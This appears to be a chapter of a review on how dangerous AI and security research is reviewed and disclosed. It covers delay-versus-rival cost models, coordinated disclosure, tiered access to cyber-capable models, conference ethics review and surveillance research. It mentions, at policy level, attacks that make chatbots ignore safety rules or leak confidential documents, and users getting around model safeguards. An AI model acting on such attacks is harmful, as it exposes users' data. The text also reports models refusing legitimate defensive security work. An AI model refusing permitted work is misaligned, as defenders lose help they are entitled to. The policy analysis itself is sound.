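*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a study of how people manipulate the sources that AI search engines cite. The researchers published their results because companies already sold such services, defenders needed the measurements more than manipulators did, and withholding them would have left policymakers without evidence. They withheld the templates for generating the misleading content. An independent reviewer might have reached the same decision, but the researchers didn't need a review board to write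 down their reasons.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. It found that 44% stated both harms and benefits, but only 7% documented how the authors had weighed them and reached a decision.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory discovers how to make a widely used product reveal its customers' data. The review board immediately and privately tells the manufacturer, which needs six months to build a fix (d = 6). The board delays publication for those six months (D = 6), but a rival will publish the same attack after r months.

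The attack does 10 units of harm a month (h = 10) while it is public and there is no fix. Each month of delay loses 3 units of benefit (c = 3), for example because others cannot yet build on the research. The review itself uses resources worth 20 units (F = 20).

Each month of delay therefore gains 7 units, until either the board or the rival publishes. The number of useful months is the smaller of D and r, written min(D, r), which gives:

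Net gain = (h − c) × min(D, r) − F

The table compares a slow rival, a fast rival, and a slow rival when no fix is possible. The last case covers three years.

| | Fix in 6 months, r = 9 | Fix in 6 months, r = 1 | No fix, r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of exposure if the laboratory publishes at once | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Months of exposure after the delay | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Harm avoided | 60 | 10 | 60 |
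| Benefit lost | 18 | 3 | 18 |
| Cost of review | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Net gain | 22 | −13 | 22 |

When a fix is on the way, the delay does at least as much good as harm if the rival is at least 2.9 months behind. The formula applies only while the delay is no longer than the time needed for the fix. After that, further delay loses 3 units a month and prevents nothing. The benefit also depends on the board telling the manufacturer at once. If the board held back the paper and told nobody, the manufacturer would start work only on publication, and the six months of exposure would come later.

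Where no fix exists, the same delay removes 6 of 36 months of exposure rather than all 6. The delay is still worth 22 units, but 300 units of harm remain, so it would do little to reduce voice fraud over three years. The board would do better to consider withholding the trained model for longer or giving access only to vetted users, since each extra month gains 7 units until a rival publishes.

The formula conflicts with one part of Shevlane and Dafoe's advice. They would have researchers disregard the argument that another group will soon publish the same research, and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten laboratories each justify publishing by pointing to the other nine, all ten will publish. But a board that ignores rivals will sometimes accept the drawbacks of a delay that protects almost nobody, because another group soon publishes the same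 result.

The best compromise is to count only rivals whom the board cannot persuade to wait. If the rival one month behind belongs to the same review scheme and agrees to hold its paper for six months, and nobody else is close, the result improves from −13 to 22. A board shared by several laboratories can therefore justify delays that would be pointless for any one of them alone.

### How soon others find the same thing

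AI tools have made it much more common for several people to find the same software flaw. *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026) says that the security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Every day, different people were reporting the same bug, which had never happened before. Kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that duplicates arrived within the few days it took to get a fix accepted. In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people reported about a third of its valid security bugs more than once.

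For such flaws, r may be only days. The kernel's new documentation requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. But the developer Greg Dahlman, cited in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, argued that dropping the private period would not solve the problem, because AI had made flaws much easier to find without making them as easy to fix.

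Experiments suggest that rediscovering a flaw takes some persistence. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models below the most advanced level could find real flaws that other AI systems had already discovered. The models could find most of the flaws, but not in any single run, and four attempts found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Both studies gave the models the file containing the flaw, so an outsider who did not know where to look would probably take longer.

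The same question arises when a company withholds a whole model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would share its unreleased model Mythos Preview with a group of large companies so that they could secure their software first. By 30 April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that, unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was already generally available. OpenAI was therefore at most about three weeks behind. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's view that cyber attack abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements, so a competitor may catch up without trying to.

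Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so the company that released it cannot monitor or block its users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI described the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but cautioned that its estimate was not a prediction of when open models would match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reported that a later open model, Kimi K3, was still well below the leading models in preliminary tests.

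In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) says that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be restricted to well-intentioned users. That may be true in the long run, but a four-month head start is useful to anyone who can patch in weeks. With the invented numbers above, the delay is worth 8 units if a rival is four months behind, but it is a waste if the rival is only three weeks behind. A board must therefore decide whether it is worried about any similar model or only about one that nobody can monitor.

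### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every laboratory wants to do the right thing, the most optimistic one may decide for all of them by publishing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most consider the discovery too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details are soon widely known.

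In their model, several people each estimate the value of an action and go ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors. If the action is in fact harmful, it takes only one person's overestimate for it to happen, and this becomes more likely as the group grows. When each of N people has an independent probability p of making this mistake, the probability that at least one does is:

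1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose ten laboratories hold the same dangerous result and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. This is true even if no laboratory is reckless or greedy, and commercial rivalry would make publication more likely still.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed three ways to reduce the problem. People can share their information and reasoning before they decide. Each person can assume that they are probably the most optimistic member of the group, and so demand stronger evidence for going ahead. Or people can accept a group decision, such as a majority vote, even if they still disagree with it. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 was one of their examples of a group decision.

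Shared review could greatly reduce the chance of wrongful publication. If the ten laboratories voted, at least six would have to make the same mistake for a result to be wrongly published. If each had a 10% chance of error and the errors were independent, the probability of that would be about 0.015%. But laboratories that hire similar people and read the same papers may share a blind spot. If they always erred together, the chance of wrongful publication would be 10% with or without a vote. A board therefore needs members from outside the laboratories, who are likely to make different mistakes.

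Bostrom and colleagues admitted that history does not clearly support their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives this objection more weight, arguing that society already discourages people from acting alone and that anyone who opposes an action should point to a specific harm instead of relying on a general rule.

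Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory but thought that existing institutions often limit the damage. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials will look for those side effects. He considered the curse most important for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and said that future AI combines all three. A board could apply this by asking who could still catch a mistake after publication. With voice fraud, a bank might be able to. If nobody could, the case for a group decision is much stronger.

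### How caution can go wrong

The unilateralist's curse also applies to decisions to withhold papers. If each of ten reviewers can veto a paper and independently has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, a beneficial paper has a 65% chance of being blocked. A board that gives every member a veto will therefore block too many beneficial papers, and a majority vote is safer.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to notice because nobody sees the defence that an unpublished paper would have inspired. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) likewise warned that restrictions could concentrate power, and called for more research into both misuse and the harms of reduced openness. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes AI developers who told researchers to remove parts of their findings, and argues that an active research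 community would lead to better-tested products.

A warning can also draw attention to the misuse. After OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-2, two master's students replicated the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. Bagnall noted that language models now make it easier to work out an attack from a patch or a security announcement. In the worked example, an announcement that encouraged rivals would make r smaller, and the board might have done better to say nothing.

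Withholding a result also prevents outsiders from checking it. Anthropic withheld most details of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, arguing that publishing them before users had installed patches would put those users at risk. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found something odd in the company's data and objected that outsiders had been left with only "trust us". Both positions are reasonable, so someone independent should see the withheld material.

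*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee that signs a written decision for each restriction. The committee would record who could misuse the result and how, the likely harm, possible safeguards, the level of disclosure, and a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. It would publicly disclose that the restriction exists and the basic rationale for it. The paper claims that outsiders could then audit the decision without defeating the restriction. That should work for a withheld dataset, but not for a result that is dangerous mainly because it shows that something is possible. In such cases, the full record should go to an independent auditor instead.

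### Estimating what a board cannot measure

A board will rarely know any of the quantities in the formula with confidence. The harm per month (h) is especially uncertain for a misuse that has never happened. The board could start from the losses caused by similar tools. It could also commission an experiment that gives the result to some participants and not others, then compare what each group can do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) offers a framework for measuring this kind of harmful uplift.

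The board can estimate how soon a rival will publish (r) by asking other laboratories in confidence. It can also pay an independent team to try to reproduce the result from public sources, and allow several attempts, since *HoF-Bench* suggests that one failure proves little. The team should include people with ordinary resources, because a state and a small criminal group will take different lengths of time to reproduce the result.

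The people who must build a fix are the obvious ones to ask for an estimate of d, but they may be too optimistic. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Yet by 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them. Anthropic explained that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches, but it also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report bugs more slowly. A board should therefore ask how many other repairs are waiting, and add the time users will take to install the fix.

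The lost benefit (c) is easy to overlook because people who would have used a result may not know it exists. The board could ask a few trusted researchers what they would do with the result, and record how many people request access. It could also estimate its error rate by reviewing old papers whose consequences are known, preferably with members who don't remember what happened.

These estimates don't have to be exact. In the worked example with a slow rival, a six-month delay is worthwhile if the harm exceeds about 6.3 units a month, so reviewers who disagree about whether the harm is 8 or 15 can still agree to delay. If the rival might be either one or nine months behind, reviewers should delay when they put the chance of nine months above about 37%. If their estimates of a number fall on both sides of its threshold, the board knows to spend more time on that number.

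## How is research on attacks reviewed and disclosed?

Attacks on AI systems need to be handled differently from flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. A web browser's developer can usually fix a flaw, so holding back the details for a few months gives them time to do so. When someone finds a way to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, several companies' models may share the flaw, and sometimes nobody knows how to remove it completely.

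### Flaws in ordinary software

According to Anthropic, the software industry's long-standing convention is to publish a new flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if the patch arrives sooner. This is the usual form of coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies it to flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. The procedure has roughly five steps:

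1. Report: Anthropic privately tells the people who maintain the software, generally after a human researcher has confirmed the flaw. It labels flaws that AI discovered and suggests a patch where it can.
2. Acknowledgement: The maintainer replies. If the two disagree about how serious the flaw is, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view. If nobody replies within 30 days, it aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator.
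3. Fix: The maintainer writes a patch. Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace before it sends one project a large number of reports.
4. Deadline: The maintainer has 90 days, and may get 14 more if a fix is close. When attackers are already using a critical flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of another seven.
5. Publication: Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before it gives full technical details, so that users have time to install it. If the deadline passes without a patch, it aims to publish anyway.

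Without a disclosure deadline, a careless vendor could leave its customers exposed indefinitely. But when an overworked maintainer misses the deadline, attackers learn of a flaw that hasn't been fixed.

OpenAI has a similar policy. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI's staff and AI tools find in open-source and commercial products. In the announcement, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI said it expected more capable AI to make coordinated disclosure a necessary practice.

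The main difficulty with this kind of research is now the number of flaws it finds. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, or about 12% of those reported. Some reports were only days old, so that share should rise. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations said they expected attackers with AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

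Checking the findings also takes time. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce them. These firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed about 94% of them, but the models had produced almost 38,000 candidates. Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. This gets warnings out sooner but leaves more of the checking to maintainers who are already overloaded.

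Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that does not reveal the contents. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash, so Anthropic can't change a finding without being noticed. This partly answers Bruce Schneier's complaint that outsiders had been left to trust the company. But nobody can tell from a hash whether a flaw is real or serious, and the dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records.

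In June, the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline and Anthropic had not published them. VulnCheck also found the policy contradictory, since Anthropic promises details when a patch comes out in one passage and delays them by 45 days in another. The passages are compatible if a short notice comes first and the full details follow, but the policy should make that clear to maintainers.

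### Flaws in AI models

Almost every step of disclosure is harder when an attack works on several companies' chatbots. Suppose a researcher discovers a way to make them reveal confidential documents. The researcher could report the flaw to the developer of each model or to the businesses that built products on those models, but each might consider it someone else's problem. Telling every developer makes a leak more likely, but telling only one protects only that developer's customers.

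It may also be unclear what counts as a fix. A developer can often train a model to resist a known attack while a variation of it still works, so the weakness may be only partly repaired when the 90 days end. If one of the models is open-weight, people will keep running the old copies whatever the developer does. A fixed deadline is still useful here because it gives businesses a date by which to restrict what the chatbot can see. But the researcher should probably describe the general weakness without publishing a working example, since no patch will make the example harmless.

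Anthropic's policy for flaws in ordinary software is a partial guide to handling shared flaws. When many projects have the same weakness, Anthropic aims to notify everyone affected and give each maintainer time and help before the flaw becomes public. This depends on knowing who is affected, and there may be no complete list of the products that use a popular AI model.

The rules for outsiders who find flaws in Anthropic's own systems are less suited to the problem. In the terms of its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell anyone else that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. The researcher in the example could therefore not warn the other developers without Anthropic's permission. The request sets no time limit, although the terms also refer to the general guidelines of HackerOne, which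 hosts the bounty. Anthropic allows 90 days for flaws in other people's software, and it would be fairer to accept the same limit for its own.

Researchers may also have little legal protection. Testing a model for flaws can mean breaking its terms of service, and a company could respond by closing the researcher's account or threatening to sue. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would open disclosure programmes to a wide range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw.

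Developers' policies now contain parts of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* welcomes good-faith reports of flaws from security researchers, but its current version dates from February 2025 and so was not based on the proposal. OpenAI's outbound policy came later and covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's products. The shared system matters most for flaws common to many models, and no single company's policy can provide it.

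### Ethics review at security conferences

Coordinated disclosure governs how results are released, but some research on attacks does harm before there is a result to disclose. In the best-known case, researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux kernel without asking its developers. Their paper, now known as "hypocrite commits" after a phrase in its title, was accepted for the 2021 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading security conferences. The researchers withdrew it after the kernel's developers objected to being experimented on. Delaying publication would not have helped the developers, who had already spent time on the flawed code.

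*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces how the four conferences came to review ethics, drawing on 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 researchers, half of them senior. In the 2000s, program committees (the researchers who select papers) were small enough to meet in one room, and members raised ethical concerns as they discussed each submission. The USENIX Security Symposium first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, in a single sentence. USENIX Security and the IEEE symposium set up research ethics committees in 2022.

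Nine interviewees linked these committees to the Linux case, though one senior researcher thought the case had only sped up a change already under way. Others mentioned that many countries have no university ethics boards and that submissions had more than doubled since 2020. As in biology, review grew mainly in response to a controversy and a larger workload, and USENIX took nine years to go from one sentence to a committee.

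The IEEE symposium's committee works much like the others. When a reviewer flags a paper that raises ethical questions, one or two committee members read it, question the authors and try to settle the problem. They have no formal power to reject the paper and can only make a recommendation to the program chairs, who decide. The chairs may also publish a controversial paper with a statement on its first page. Several interviewees doubted that such statements do much good, partly because authors also post copies without them.

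Kohno and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, considered another compromise, in which a committee accepts a paper if the authors remove the part that describes unethical research. Readers would get the useful findings without seeing the conference endorse the rest. But the authors would learn that they can do unethical research as long as they leave it out of the paper. This compromise would not have been possible for "hypocrite commits", because the whole paper depended on the experiment.

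Some figures show how often papers mention ethics, but not how often committees change or stop a paper. Hantke and colleagues found ethics-related terms in 22.3% of the papers that the four conferences published in 2024, from 16.5% at ACM CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) reviewed all 1,154 papers from the top security venues that year and found that authors reported their ethical decisions inconsistently.

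The largest count of rejections comes from USENIX Security 2025, the first of the four conferences to require an ethics section. Its chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for breaking the submission rules, according to figures presented at CSET, a security research workshop. Of these, 245 came in the first of two rounds, when more than a fifth of papers failed, mainly because they had no ethics section. The number fell to 105 in the second round, probably because authors had learned the rule. Rejecting a paper for a missing section does not necessarily mean the chairs found anything wrong with the research, so a board that reported such rejections as harm prevented would greatly exaggerate its effect.

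USENIX has since relaxed its requirement for an ethics appendix. The *Announcement and Call for Papers* for 2026 required an appendix of up to one page, usually an analysis of everyone the research might affect. Researchers also had to attest that they had considered the ethics of their work and of their plans after publication. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. The *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which covers the 2027 symposium, only strongly encourages the appendix. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper, and the program committee may still reject one on ethical grounds. The organisers want to save detailed analysis for work with new or substantial risks and expect most papers to need very little.

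This change seems reasonable, because several people told Hantke and colleagues that too many rules would make authors merely comply, with some asking a language model to write the section. But the authors who most need to think about harm may be the least likely to volunteer an analysis.

The 2027 rules are firmer about openness. Authors must still include an appendix that describes their code and data and explains why they cannot share any part they withhold. USENIX accepts the risk of misuse as a reason, and its 2026 rules mentioned attack methods that did not yet have defences in place. Authors must justify withholding an attack tool but can choose whether to justify releasing it. They can also ask USENIX to delay a paper until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027. For a paper from the first round, which would otherwise appear soon after mid-January, that could give a vendor almost seven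 extra months to produce a fix.

None of this gives a conference much control over publication. USENIX allows authors to post their papers online and announce flaws publicly while reviewers are still reading. Rejected authors can submit to another conference, although two of the people interviewed thought papers published elsewhere would have little impact. As with the bird flu papers, the experiment is over before reviewers see the manuscript. Three junior researchers wanted to consult the ethics committees before starting work, but at least four senior ones thought there were too few people to make this possible. Early advice would have helped the Linux developers far more than any decision about the paper. To prevent such experiments, an AI review board will need staff who can answer questions before the work begins.

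### Who may use the strongest models

In 2026 the dangerous result was often a model that could find and exploit flaws itself, and the developer decided who could use it. In April, Anthropic initially kept access narrow, giving Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and let open-source maintainers apply for access through a separate programme.

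In the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. At first, partners had to keep their findings within the programme, so a company that found a flaw in a widely used component might have been unable to warn others who relied on it. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic changed these terms in May to let partners share findings and tools with regulators, maintainers or the public, provided they followed the usual standards of responsible disclosure. An Anthropic spokeswoman, quoted by Tech Brew, said the partners themselves had originally asked for confidentiality.

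In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to the Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). New participants had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted to join. In August, Anthropic made the cyber abilities of a later model, Mythos 5, available to defenders through security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

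OpenAI had begun vetting users earlier, in a February pilot described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who is using them.

GPT-6 Astra was a harder test because it was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities in the company's own safety rules. In September, OpenAI first released it only to vetted participants. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that other users complained, and that chief executive Sam Altman apologised and promised wider access soon. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that at launch the model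 would help with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but refused to write exploits. Ordinary customers can now use Astra with these safeguards, which OpenAI relaxes only for approved organisations.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI's arrangement for Astra withholds only its most dangerous uses. OpenAI's method preserves more of the benefit, since a company that wants help with its accounts doesn't have to prove that it does security work. But it fails if users can get around the safeguards, which also block some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into frequent refusals from leading models.

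Both developers have since replaced their early arrangements with formal tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since 6 October 2026, and OpenAI has two tiers under the name Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as responding to intrusions and confirming reported flaws | Proof of identity, a description of the work and basic account security |
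| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Background checks and evidence of competence, such as professional certificates or accreditation |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and a need that the lower tiers cannot meet |
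| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but not from Astra | Identity checks, and a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals from Astra, and access to specialised cyber models | Stronger checks, with separate approval for the newest cyber model |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government and sets no target time for them. Most participants must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the second application. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

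Anthropic defines a suitable applicant more precisely than OpenAI does. Its Red Team tier lists acceptable evidence in detail, so a testing firm can work out beforehand whether it is likely to qualify. OpenAI's criteria include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves more room for judgement and makes a refusal harder to dispute. However, Anthropic's list may exclude skilled newcomers who have no certificates or published work. Neither company lets independent researchers apply for its offensive tier.

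### A norm of the field or company policy?

Coordinated disclosure was a norm in the security field before any of these models existed. Outsiders can tell when a company departs from it, as VulnCheck did when it counted the late findings. Anthropic could also refer its partners to the usual standards in May rather than invent its own. But the norm is under strain now that the Linux kernel requires public reports of AI-found bugs.

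Companies still mostly decide for themselves who gets access to restricted models. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have adopted similar access tiers. This may be the start of a norm, but it could also be a response to the same commercial pressures, since each company wants to sell to security teams without being responsible for a disaster. Both chose their own criteria and changed them several times within a year. A security firm that Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI, and neither company has to explain a difference in outcome. Because nobody can vet the users of an open-weight model, a norm for the whole field would also have to cover the decision to release one.

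The restrictions were still worthwhile, because they gave maintainers a head start and no outside body was ready to make the decisions in April 2026. But a company that decides who may use its product to defend themselves has a conflict of interest, even when it decides well. Anthropic suggested that month that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to run such large cybersecurity projects. Six months later, Anthropic was still running its access programme itself, and the US government took part in reviewing only the highest tier.

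## How is surveillance research reviewed?

Coordinated disclosure helps little with surveillance research, because the harm often comes from a system that works as its buyer intended. Reviewers therefore have to judge what the system is for.

People identified by a surveillance system are also badly placed to object, and researchers rarely consult them beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) suggests weighing whether the people harmed are likely to learn of the injury, trace it to its source, report it and obtain redress. Customers of a hacked company often receive a letter about it, but someone whom the police stop because a camera picked out her face may never find out why.

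### From vision papers to surveillance patents

The main evidence that research contributes to surveillance comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In 2025 *Nature* published a study by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues that examined papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), a leading meeting. It covered more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 and more than 23,000 patents that cited them, according to the publisher's summary in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*.

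The researchers read and coded by hand a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents that cited such papers, as Clark reported in *Computer vision research feeds surveillance tech as patent links spike 5×*. They found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, such as their faces, everyday activities or the homes and streets they use. Across the whole collection, the number of papers linked to surveillance-enabling patents was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s. The United States and China produced by far the most of these papers. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT were among the leading institutions, according to The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025).

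The researchers coded the papers by hand partly because the papers often call people "objects". A keyword search would miss a paper on "object detection" whose objects are pedestrians. Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, told 404 Media in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this language makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. It also makes a reviewer's job harder, since the title and abstract may not indicate who will be filmed.

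The figures support a narrower claim than some headlines made. Extracting data about people has uses other than surveillance, such as helping a car brake for pedestrians. A patent can cover a product that nobody builds and cite papers that the inventors didn't need. The sample appears to include only papers cited by patents, so the 90% may not hold for the rest of the field. With only 100 papers, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The fivefold rise is in absolute numbers, over a period when the conference itself grew a great deal, and the data end in 2020.

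Even so, the link is too common to blame on a few careless laboratories. ScienceBlog quotes the researchers as calling it "a pervasive fieldwide norm". A review board for surveillance research would therefore find possible cases throughout the field, whereas a board for AI attacks can pick out the papers that describe attacks.

### Face recognition and consent

In 2018 a Wiley journal published a paper on recognising ethnicity from faces. The researchers had photographed 100 Uyghur, 100 Tibetan and 100 Korean students at a Chinese university for ethnic minorities. They looked for the parts of the face that best predicted a student's group. The best region gave an accuracy of 78%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

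The authors suggested that the work might help anthropologists. But IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* describes how Chinese police widely use cameras that alert them to anyone who looks Uyghur. Several large Chinese companies have offered the technology.

A graduate student's tweet brought the paper to wide attention in May 2019. That November, Wiley defended it as being about "a specific technology, not any application of that technology". Wiley added that developers had designed face recognition mostly around white people, and that studying other groups enriched the field. That is a fair argument for testing ordinary face recognition on more varied faces, but this paper was about sorting people by ethnicity, and it found the facial regions unsuitable for general face recognition.

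Complaints about the application had not led to a retraction. In August 2021, however, Curtin University in Australia, where one author had worked, called for one after concluding that he had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethics approval. The consent form did not tell students that the study would try to identify ethnicities, and the Chinese university's approval letter was dated two months after the paper was submitted. Wiley, which had already published an expression of concern, said it was reviewing the matter again. By then the author had resigned and become a professor at a leading Chinese university.

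The IEEE, an engineering society and publisher, did retract a separate study based on the same photographs. It explained that the database no longer existed and that the authors had not answered its question about consent.

Doubts about consent have also led to retractions in genetics. In December 2021, the journal *Human Genetics* retracted a study of DNA from ethnic groups across China after a two-year campaign by the Belgian engineer Yves Moreau (The Intercept, 2021). Another journal later retracted 18 papers he had questioned, citing inconsistencies between the consent documents and the research (Pesquisa FAPESP). Moreau had also been pressing Wiley since 2019 to retract the face paper.

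Publishers can act on consent because they already have rules about it and can ask to see the forms. However, they acted late, after outsiders complained. Three years passed between the publication of the face paper and Curtin's finding, and anyone could read the method during that time. Retracting a paper warns readers not to rely on it, but people who have already learned the method can still use it.

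### Datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset looks like a stronger measure, since researchers need data to train and test their systems. The two best-known withdrawals date from April 2019. DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus, and its creators released it in 2016 to test software that follows people from camera to camera. MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers released the same year, contained about 10 million photographs of people described as celebrities, though many were fairly ordinary people.

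The creators of DukeMTMC and a Microsoft dataset took them down after independent researchers and journalists reported that people in the pictures had not given consent and that companies tied to mass surveillance were using both datasets. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper, because the team had broken the university ethics board's guidelines by filming outdoors instead of indoors and releasing the data without protections. Microsoft gave no ethical reason and told the Financial Times only that "the research challenge is over". Neither team asked people to stop using the data when it withdrew its dataset.

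Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced what happened next. They collected papers that cited the two datasets, a third called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or material derived from any of them. They then examined 946 papers, including about a fifth of those for each withdrawn dataset. Many papers published in 2020 still used the withdrawn data:

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
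|---|---|---|
| Papers examined, all years | 275 | 276 |
| Uses found in papers from 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| Of these, through the original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Through derived datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Through models already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Rough total for 2020, at five times the sample | 365 | 270 |

Taking down the original datasets did little because researchers mostly used derivatives of them. One derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, accounted for 63 of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC. Its makers had cropped images of people from the video to test re-identification, the task of recognising the same person in images from different cameras. MS-Celeb-1M itself was still available from file-sharing sites, and 20 software repositories still included models trained on it.

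Some of the 2020 papers must have been under way before the withdrawals, so the table does not show that hundreds of researchers knowingly ignored the withdrawals. But Peng and colleagues considered their counts too low, because they could not find every derived dataset and mostly did not look beyond published research. A company or police force that trained a system on the data would not appear in the table.

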